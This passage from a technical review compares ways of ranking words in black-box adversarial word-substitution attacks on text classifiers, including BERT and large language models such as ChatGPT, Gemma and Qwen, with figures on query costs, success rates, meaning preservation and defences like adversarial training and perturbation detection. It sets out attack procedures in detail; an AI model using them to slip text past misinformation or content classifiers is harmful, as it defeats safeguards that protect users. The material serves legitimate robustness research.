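Ranking words does not necessarily reduce the number of queries. Random order used fewer queries per successful attack than the replacement score in all 15 settings, because it uses none to score words. On Yelp with word-vector substitutes, it averaged 61 queries, compared with 187 for the replacement score. These averages exclude failed attacks, which makes random order look better by comparison if the ranking also succeeds on harder texts. When Yoo and colleagues gave every method the same query budget, the replacement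 and deletion scores beat random order at all but the smallest budgets.

### Greedy search and beam search

A fixed ranking becomes outdated as the text changes. Greedy search avoids this by trying every substitute for every word, keeping the one that lowers F the most, and repeating the process on the altered text. For a sentence of 20 words with 5 substitutes each, the first round takes 100 queries, the second 95, and so on, up to 1,050 in total. An attack with a fixed ranking needs at most 120, not counting the query on the original text.

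On the made-up classifier, greedy search therefore misspells only the two necessary words, "superb" and then "good".

Beam search keeps several altered texts after each round. The number it keeps is the beam width, so greedy search is a beam search of width 1. A wider beam helps when two words are equally strong. When "great" replaces "good", for example, greedy search has to break a five-way tie, but a beam of width 4 keeps at least one text in which "great" or "superb" is misspelled. The next round misspells the other word.

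In the experiments of Yoo and colleagues, rescoring helped most on movie reviews with HowNet substitutes. In that setting, greedy search fooled BERT on 78.6% of texts with 214 queries, compared with 53.6% and 58 queries for the replacement score. It also did better than PWWS, which needed almost as many queries. Across all 15 settings, greedy search beat PWWS by about 1.5 points on average and used fewer queries in 8 of them.

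Widening the beam from 1 to 8 raised the success rate by only about 2 points on average, and on Yelp it took five to seven times as many queries. Particle swarm optimisation, which repeatedly alters and recombines a population of texts, had a success rate 1.2% higher on average than the width-8 beam, but used about six times as many queries.

Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular, meaning that a change has less effect the more changes the attacker has already made. Greedy search does well on such problems, which would explain why wider beams add so little. The made-up classifier behaves the opposite way, because misspelling "good" has an effect only once "superb" is gone. Such redundancy is probably not the main obstacle in most of the texts they attacked, though it may matter in some.

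They recommend beam search for texts of one or two sentences and a fixed ranking for longer ones, because the number of queries that greedy and beam search need grows with the square of the text's length. On very short texts with few valid substitutes, a ranking can take more queries than greedy search, because it also scores words that the attack cannot alter. On SNLI with word-vector substitutes, greedy search took 7 queries per success and ranking by the replacement score took 22.

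### How strictly the attack must preserve meaning

Success rates depend heavily on which substitutes count as valid. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) argue in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that most successful attacks break the usual requirement that the altered text keep its meaning. They showed crowd workers 100 word swaps from each of four attacks, with the surrounding words, and asked whether each swap preserved the meaning. TextFooler did best, but only 24% of its swaps scored above 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

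They call an attack valid if every swap in it is valid. If p is the share of valid swaps, an attack with i swaps is valid with probability pⁱ, assuming that the swaps are independent. The overall share of valid attacks is then

Σ (share of attacks with i swaps) × pⁱ.

By this estimate, about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid, and about 1% for BAE, the weakest of the four.

The formula also implies that the choice of ranking may matter more than it appears to from success rates alone. With p = 0.24, an attack with two swaps is valid 5.8% of the time, but one with four swaps only 0.3%. Among attacks that use the same kind of substitute, the ranking that needs fewer swaps should therefore produce many more valid texts.

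Jin and colleagues had reached a much more favourable result. Their judges compared whole sentences, and the average similarity for movie reviews was 0.91, on a scale where 1 meant similar and 0.5 meant ambiguous. Hauser and colleagues think that people overlook small changes unless the altered words are highlighted. That is plausible, but their standard is stricter than necessary for an attack on a classifier. A swap can change what a review says about the plot and leave it just as negative, so an attack that they count as invalid may still expose a real error by the classifier.

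They also measured how much TextFooler gains by comparing each new text with the previous version instead of the original. These are TextFooler's success rates against BERT under different limits, where the original code requires a word similarity of at least 0.5 and a sentence similarity of about 0.88:

| Word limit | Sentence limit | AG's News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
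| 0.5 | 0.88, compared with the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, compared with the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, compared with the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, compared with the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

In its original form, the limit on sentence similarity made almost no difference. Jin and colleagues had found much the same: when they removed it, after-attack accuracy on movie reviews fell only from 11.5% to 6.2%. When the limit instead compared the altered text with the original, the success rate on AG's News fell by 60 points. No change of ranking in the experiments of Yoo and colleagues had nearly as large an effect. Comparing the success rates of two attacks therefore gives little information about their rankings if their similarity limits differ.

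TextFooler's success also seems to come partly from its use of rare words. On AG's News, the words it replaced occurred a median of 736 times in the training data, while their substitutes occurred a median of 18 times. BERT may misclassify the altered texts because the new words were rare in its training data, whatever their meaning.

Hauser and colleagues tested a defence that also uses a word ranking. During training, they picked the words with the largest gradients, replaced them with random neighbours and kept the label. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp. They then classified eight randomly altered copies of each attacked text and added up the outputs, which lowered the rate to about 4% on both datasets.

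That last figure is probably too optimistic, because the attacker had queried the model without this final step. An attacker who queried the full system could adapt to it, but the random copies would still make the scores noisy and the right words harder to find.

### LIME against single-word masking

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* compares LIME with single-word masking inside a beam search. For each word, a masked language model generates substitutes that fit the context, and the attack may also delete the word or leave it unchanged.

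The BODEGA score in the table combines success with similarity in meaning and spelling, and higher is better for the attacker. The RoBERTa classifier had been trained on adversarial texts:

| Task and classifier | LIME: BODEGA | Queries | Masking: BODEGA | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking, LSTM | 0.751 | 2,597 | 0.764 | 1,549 |
| News bias, LSTM | 0.891 | 1,529 | 0.903 | 666 |
| Rumours, BERT | 0.538 | 16,343 | 0.687 | 5,947 |
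| Fact checking, BERT | 0.804 | 5,520 | 0.779 | 733 |
| Fact checking, RoBERTa | 0.811 | 557 | 0.811 | 112 |
| Covid-19, RoBERTa, wide beam | 0.486 | 9,714 | 0.585 | 5,505 |
| Covid-19, RoBERTa, narrow beam | 0.550 | 1,858 | 0.532 | 973 |

LIME clearly did better in only two of the seven comparisons, and it needed more queries in all seven. The Covid-19 comparison with the wide beam appears to use only ten texts, so it is weak evidence.

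LIME's best result, for fact checking with BERT, may also have relied on a larger sample. The researchers say they cut LIME's sample from 5,000 altered texts to 500 to save queries, but LIME took nearly 4,800 more queries than masking on this task. Scoring with 500 samples cannot directly account for that difference, so either this run used the full 5,000 or LIME's ranking made the search much longer.

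With either ranking, the attack fooled the classifier on at least 99% of texts in every comparison except the one on rumours, which leaves little room for a better ranking to raise the success rate. A beam search with many substitutes can often make up for a poor ranking. On rumours, the attack succeeded on 70% of texts with LIME and 90% with masking. Those texts average 146 words, so LIME may have had too few samples to score each word reliably.

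The attack can also succeed without preserving the text's meaning. In a separate evaluation, human judges found that only 7% of its altered texts preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical. One substitution turned "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" into "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". All of the judged texts came from the fact-checking task, and nearly all had been written to fool the hardened RoBERTa, so the figures may be better on other tasks.

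### Finding the words an attacker altered

A defender needs the ranking to place altered words near the top. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* tests how well rankings do this on texts altered by TextFooler, DeepWordBug and BERT-Attack, which takes its substitutes from a masked language model. The classifiers are RoBERTa and DeBERTa, both variants of BERT.

GPS masks each of the 20 top-ranked words in turn and measures how far the network's vector for the whole text moves. A small LSTM uses these distances and the importance scores to predict whether someone has altered the text.

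The experiments measure the quality of a ranking by normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more credit for altered words near the top. An altered word at rank r earns 1/log₂(r + 1), and dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. If a text has two altered words and they rank first and fourth, the score is

(1 + 0.431) / (1 + 0.631) = 0.88.

Ranking by the size of the gradient found the altered words best. On Yelp reviews with at most six altered words, the top 20 contained more than 80% of them. The table gives the detector's average accuracy over all 18 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier:

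| Ranking | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 88.5% |
| Gradient × attention (Grad-SAM) | 84.6% |
| Attention rollout | 79.1% |
| Random | 77.5% |

Choosing words at random does surprisingly well because altered texts are unstable as a whole. Masking a random word moved an altered text's vector about 1.9 times as far as an unaltered text's, and the ratio was almost the same for the words with the largest gradients. The ranking improves the detector, but much of the detector's accuracy does not depend on it.

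The benefit of finding the altered words also varied by attack. Rankings that were better at finding them gave more accurate detection for BERT-Attack (a rank correlation of 0.66) and TextFooler (0.52), but not for DeepWordBug (−0.10). DeepWordBug's misspellings may change the text's vector so much that the detector detects them whichever words it masks. On film reviews altered by DeepWordBug, masking randomly chosen words already gave about 93% accuracy.

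The gradient can do well here despite its uneven results in attacks because the two tasks need different rankings. The attacker needs to know which words the correct label depends on in the original text, while the defender ranks the words of a text that already has the wrong label. In the PWWS example, "dull" had the lowest deletion score before the attack, but once "dreary" replaces it and the label changes to negative, "dreary" has the highest.

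GPS adds up the gradients of a word's subwords, so a rare or misspelled word that splits into many pieces tends to score higher. Yoo and colleagues averaged over the pieces instead. Adding up the pieces may also explain part of the gradient ranking's lead over random choice, but it can't explain the lead over the two attention-based rankings, which add them up too.

The experiments did not include the deletion or replacement score, so they do not show that ranking by gradient works best for this purpose. A defender who runs the classifier could use any of these rankings.

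### Large language models as classifiers

These comparisons used LSTMs, BERT and close relatives of BERT. No comparable benchmark seems to exist for large language models used as classifiers, where an attacker may not receive probabilities.

*Confidence Elicitation* (2025) replaces the missing probabilities by asking the model how confident it is in its answer. The attacker ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the stated confidence. The paper reports that adding this ranking can make its attack more effective. It uses deletion because, it says, attention scores and word saliency require knowledge of the model's inner workings. That is true of attention, but the saliency in PWWS needs only the model's outputs, so an attacker could also try the replacement score with stated confidence.

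A model's stated confidence is likely to be coarser than a probability. If it stays the same after most deletions, many words will tie, and the ranking will separate only the few whose removal changes it. The method also measures the size of the change, and if it ignores the direction, a word that counts against the label could rank as high as one that supports it.

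## Ranking words with few queries or with labels only

Scoring the words of a text by deletion or replacement takes one query per word before the attacker tries any changes. The price of these queries may be less of an obstacle than the risk of exposure. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, estimate that 1,000 queries to a Google service cost $0.50 to $1.

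### When a ranking pays for itself

Call a word vulnerable if one of its substitutes changes the label. Suppose a text has n words with T substitutes each, and v of the words are vulnerable. Scoring every word takes n queries, and if the ranking is perfect, trying the substitutes of the top word takes up to T more. An attacker who picks words at random reaches a vulnerable one after (n + 1)/(v + 1) words on average, and spends T queries on each. Leaving out the query on the original text, the two approaches compare as follows:

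| Text | Ranking first | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words, 1 vulnerable, 5 substitutes each | 25 | 52.5 |
| 20 words, 1 vulnerable, 1 substitute each | 21 | 10.5 |
| 200 words, 1 vulnerable, 5 substitutes each | 205 | 502.5 |
| 200 words, 10 vulnerable, 5 substitutes each | 205 | 91 |

Ranking the words of a short text is not worth the queries if strict similarity limits leave only one substitute per word. On a long text, ranking takes more queries with every added word, while the number needed to find a vulnerable word at random depends on how common such words are. This may help explain why random order used fewer queries per success than the replacement score in all 15 settings of the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues.

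Text length matters even more when the number of queries is fixed. With a limit of 100, an attacker who uses one query on the original text and one on each word has 79 left after scoring a 20-word text, but runs out about halfway through scoring a 200-word text.

### Deleting half the text at a time

Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, search for the most important word by repeatedly halving the text. Their method deletes each half in turn and keeps the one whose deletion lowered F more. It then splits that half the same way and continues until one word is left. This takes about 2 × log₂(n) queries for n words, or roughly 9 for 20 words and 15 for 200. To find the next word, the method reuses the scores it already has and searches the most promising unsplit part.

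On "good plot superb cast dull ending", deleting the first three words lowers F by 0.612, and deleting the last three raises it by 0.072. The search continues in the first half, where deleting "good plot" changes nothing and deleting "superb" lowers F by 0.150. This finds "superb" in four queries. Two more queries show a tie between "good" and "plot", bringing the total to six, as many as scoring every word would take. The search also ranks "good" above "cast" and "ending", which the deletion score does not.

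Ghosh and Rusert ran the search on 1,000 texts each from AG's News and IMDB. Finding the top ten words took 36 queries on AG's News, compared with 40 for scoring every word, and 57 on IMDB, compared with 231. The search often finds different words than scoring every word does. On IMDB, its top ten lacked the word with the highest deletion score in 583 of the 1,000 reviews.

How many queries halving saves also depends on how many words the attack has to alter. When the attack could alter any number of words in IMDB reviews, halving took 526 queries on average, more than the 407 for the full ranking, because it scored both the parts and most of the single words.

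### Reusing what earlier texts revealed

An attacker with many texts to alter can reuse word scores across them. *CRank* (Chen and Liu, 2021) masks every word except the one being scored. In its best version, the query is always three mask tokens, the word, and three more mask tokens, so a word has the same score in every text and needs only one query. If 1,000 sentences of 20 words contain 5,000 different words, this takes an average of 5 queries per sentence instead of 20. For a single text, it reduces the number of queries only if the text repeats words.

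CRank scores a word by the value of F on the masked text. On the shared example, this ranks "superb" and "good" first, as did scoring each word on its own. But ignoring context makes the ranking worse when there is negation. In "not bad film", "not" and "film" both score 0.5 on their own, though deleting "not" lowers F by 0.762 and deleting "film" doesn't change it.

Chen and Liu report that CRank cuts queries by 75% and lowers the success rate by only 1 point on average. The success rate fell by 10 points on IMDB and rose by 8 on AG's News. The rise may occur because several words in a news report indicate the same topic, so deleting one changes little, but each reveals the topic on its own. The paper does not test this explanation.

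Li and Yang learn the ranking from the attack's earlier queries. Each query is an altered text, and its result shows whether the alteration changed the label. They fit a logistic regression that predicts this result from the words in the query, then rank the words of the next text by their coefficients. Only the first text needs the usual scoring. They also narrow the choice of synonyms. If a substitution lowered F a lot, the attack next tries synonyms that lie in a similar direction in word-vector space.

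They claim 3 to 30 times fewer queries, but the large reductions are for a genetic attack, which repeatedly alters and recombines a population of texts. This attack used 6,493 queries per IMDB review before the change and 212 after. The figures for the original attack come from another paper, so different settings may account for part of the difference. For TextFooler, queries fell by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.8.

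On IMDB, the new ranking alone reduced TextFooler's queries from 1,134 to 430. Scoring words without queries saves only about 215 on an average review, so the rest of the saving must come from testing fewer synonyms. The regression learns from attack results rather than deletions, so it may steer the attack away from words that have no harmful substitute. The attack also changed 8.7% of the words instead of 6.1%.

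### A dictionary of substitutions

Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, claim the lowest query count of any attack on sentiment classifiers. They prepare a dictionary that ranks whole substitutions, such as "brilliant" to "brainy", instead of words. To build it, they run a version of TextFooler on IMDB reviews that contain common words and record which substitutions changed the label. Each substitution's score adds up three things:

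- how far it lowers the classifier's confidence
- its weight in an adapted LIME model
- how often it has changed a label

The attack then subtracts a penalty for changing the meaning. It applies the highest-scoring substitutions, up to 30, until the label changes, and then undoes any that were unnecessary.

Against BERT on IMDB, the best version succeeded on 99.70% of reviews with an average of 27.49 queries. The closest rival, E2A, succeeded on 99.36% with 39.26. But the best version had already adjusted its scores in 2,000 earlier attacks on the same classifier, and its average excludes the queries from those attacks and from the roughly 100,000 attacks used to build the dictionary. It uses about 12 fewer queries per text than E2A, so even if each attack used to build the dictionary had taken only one query, the attacker would have to alter more than 8,000 texts to make up for them.

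A fairer figure comes from a dictionary that Enhos and colleagues built on a similar model and used on the target without adjustment. Attacks with this dictionary took an average of 31.22 queries and succeeded on 97.73% of reviews.

The comparison with TextFooler is harder to trust. TextFooler uses one query per word just to score the words, yet Enhos and colleagues report 106.73 queries for it, fewer than half the number of words in an average IMDB review. Either their reviews were unusually short or their count leaves out part of the attack.

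### Success rates beside query counts

The table compares each method with the ranking or attack it was meant to improve. The success rates in the halving and regression rows come from the published accuracies before and after the attack. Only rates within a row are comparable, because the classifiers and permitted changes differ:

| Method and texts | Original: success | Queries | Cheaper version: success | Queries |
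|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, Yelp | 52.6% | 222 | 47.1% | 150 |
| Halving, IMDB | 44.4% | 317 | 28.5% | 173 |
| Halving, AG's News | 37.1% | 125 | 35.3% | 127 |
| CRank, movie-review sentences | 75.9% | 23 | 75.6% | 12 |
| CRank, IMDB | 73.2% | 233 | 62.8% | 43 |
| CRank, AG's News | 51.5% | 50 | 59.4% | 21 |
| Regression, IMDB | 84.5% | 1,134 | 84.7% | 404 |
| Regression, Yelp | 93.1% | 827 | 97.2% | 471 |
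| Regression, AG's News | 86.7% | 357 | 87.0% | 188 |
| Dictionary from a similar model, IMDB | 99.0% | 107 | 97.7% | 31 |

The halving rows are for BERT with at most 15 altered words, and the CRank rows are averages over a convolutional network and an LSTM. The regression rows are for TextFooler attacks on BERT.

Halving and CRank save the most queries on IMDB, where the reviews are long, but their attack success also drops most there. The regression avoids this drop, perhaps because it learns which alterations work on the target, but it has to attack many similar texts first.

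### When the classifier returns only a label

All of these methods need F to rank the first words. In the label-only setting, the only score the attacker can give a text is 1 if the classifier still gives the original label and 0 if it does not.

In "good plot superb cast dull ending", no single deletion changes the label, so every deletion score is 0. The temporal scores do slightly better because they remove more words. Suppose the classifier answers "negative" when F is exactly 0.5:

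| Word | Deletion score | Head score | Tail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| superb | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| plot, cast, dull or ending | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Good" gets a head score of 1 because adding it to an empty text changes the label to positive, and "superb" gets a tail score of 1 because adding it to "cast dull ending" does the same. Together, the two scores identify the right two words, but this is partly luck, because every head score would be 0 if the classifier labeled ties positive. In general, a temporal score differs from 0 only at a word where the label switches, which may happen once or not at all in a text of 200 words.

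### Fitting a linear model to labels

An attacker can learn more from labels by removing several words at once. *LimeAttack* does this with LIME, in four steps:

1. It makes as many altered copies of the text as the text has words, replacing random words in each copy with the mask token.
2. It queries the classifier with every copy and records 1 for the correct label and 0 for any other.
3. It fits a linear model that predicts this number from which words are present, and uses each word's coefficient as its score.
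4. It replaces the top-ranked words with synonyms in a beam search of width 10.

Without F, the beam search cannot rank the unsuccessful texts by how close they came to changing the label, so it keeps a mix of the texts most similar to the original, the least similar and some random ones.

On the shared example, a linear model fitted to all 64 versions gives "good" and "superb" 0.5 each and the other words 0, which is the ideal ranking, obtained from labels alone. But LimeAttack would make only six copies. If it masked each word with probability ½, each copy would have a one in four chance of losing both "good" and "superb". The chance that all six copies keep at least one of the two words is (3/4)⁶, or 18%. In that case, every label is positive, and the model can't use the labels to rank the words.

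The paper also weights the copies by their distance from the original, but its printed formula puts every weight between 0.998 and 1, so the weighting has practically no effect.

Limited to 100 queries and to altering at most 10% of the words, LimeAttack fooled BERT on 29.2% of movie-review sentences and 14.6% of AG's News articles. The best of the four earlier label-only attacks reached 27.0% and 13.7%. The leads are small and depend on the search as well as the word ranking.

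A separate test isolates the effect of the ranking, though with a budget of 1,000 queries. Ranking words with LIME instead of choosing them at random raised the success rate from 30.1% to 39.3% on one set of movie-review sentences and from 32.1% to 36.5% on another, with slightly fewer queries on both. The gain may be smaller with a budget of 100 queries, because scoring the words takes up a larger share of it. For a 200-word text, scoring one copy per word would already exceed that budget.

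The paper says that LIME had no significant advantage over the deletion score when the attacker could see probabilities, but gives no figures. This conflicts with Chai and colleagues' results for LIME and SHAP.

### Learning from texts that already fool the classifier

*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) first replaces words at random until the label changes, which usually alters far more words than necessary. It then restores or replaces a few words at a time, keeps the new text if the label is still wrong, and uses each result to estimate which words matter.

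This works because restoring one word often brings back the correct label, whereas altering one word rarely removes it. Suppose the attacker has misspelled every word of the shared example except "dull", so the label is negative. Restoring either "good" or "superb" makes it positive again, but restoring "plot", "cast" or "ending" does not. Five queries therefore separate the two decisive words from the three useless ones, though deleting any single word from the original text gave no information.

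TextHacker keeps a weight table with one row per word. Each row has an entry for the original word and one for each of four synonyms, and the sum of the row is the word's importance. When the attack restores a word and the label stays wrong, it adds 0.5 to the original word's entry and subtracts 1 from the synonym's entry, so the sum falls by 0.5. When the correct label returns, it subtracts 0.5 and adds 1 instead, so the sum rises by 0.5. In the example, "good" and "superb" end up at 0.5 and the three useless words at −0.5. The attack is then more likely to restore words with low sums. In practice, it can change up to five words at once and updates the entries for all of them based on the combined result, so the table is noisier than in this example.

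Yu and colleagues allowed 2,000 queries and changes to up to 25% of the words. TextHacker fooled BERT on 81.5% of IMDB reviews and 63.2% of AG's News articles, compared with 78.8% and 54.7% for the better of two earlier label-only attacks.

The weight table mainly helps the attack change fewer words. On IMDB, the same search without the table succeeded on 79.6% of reviews but altered 6.2% of the words, compared with 3.4% for the full attack. This is to be expected, because the attack learns the ranking only after it has found an adversarial text.

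TextHacker can learn little from 100 queries. In the *LimeAttack* experiments, it fooled BERT on only 12.9% of AG's News articles. Those experiments also set a stricter limit on altered words, so the smaller number of queries explains only part of the drop.

### Language models that return no probabilities

*LimeAttack* also tested older large language models on 100 movie-review sentences. With 100 queries, its attack succeeded on 61% of the sentences against GPT-3 and 25% against the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT.

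Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *PivotAttack* that LimeAttack can miss words that matter in combination because it scores words one by one. Their attack looks for a small "pivot set" of words that keeps the label the same when other words change. To test a set, it keeps those words, replaces random other words with the unknown token, and measures how often the label stays the same. It adds words to the set until that share is high enough, spending most of its queries on the sets that are hardest to tell apart. It then replaces the words in the set with synonyms.

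The test finds words that are enough to keep the label, but an attacker may have to change other words too. In the shared example, "superb" alone keeps the label positive whatever happens to the other words, so the search can stop there. Replacing "superb" then fails because "good" still keeps the label positive. The attack continues with the other words in the order of their own test results, starting with "good".

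The table gives success rates with 100 queries. Qwen2.5 has 1.5 billion parameters, and "zero-shot" means that the model had no training for the task:

| Classifier | Texts | PivotAttack | LimeAttack | TextHacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Movie-review sentences | 47.5% | 40.1% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | Movie-review sentences | 62.2% | 51.2% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | Movie-review sentences | 44.1% | 43.1% | 42.8% |
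| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | Movie-review sentences | 32.1% | 30.0% | 29.6% |
| BERT | Yelp | 9.7% | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | Yelp | 39.8% | 38.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | Yelp | 16.1% | 13.5% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | Yelp | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

Fine-tuning protected Qwen2.5 against the attacks, and its effect was far larger than the differences between them. Against the fine-tuned model, the three attacks differed by at most 2.5 points on these texts, which is too little to show that one ranking is better.

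The pivot set seems to help against an LSTM. Choosing its words at random lowered PivotAttack's success rate from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46.0% on movie-review sentences. But on Yelp, the version with random words still had a higher success rate than LimeAttack (11.9%), so part of PivotAttack's lead comes from something other than the ranking.

Guo and colleagues treat the label-only attack as sampling from a distribution of altered texts. They report that their attack significantly outperformed earlier label-only attacks on six pre-2025 models, including LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o.

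An attacker can instead rank words by a language model's stated confidence, as *Confidence Elicitation* does. Asking the model to give its confidence as a number between 0 and 1 weakened the attack, which the paper attributes to a coarser signal.
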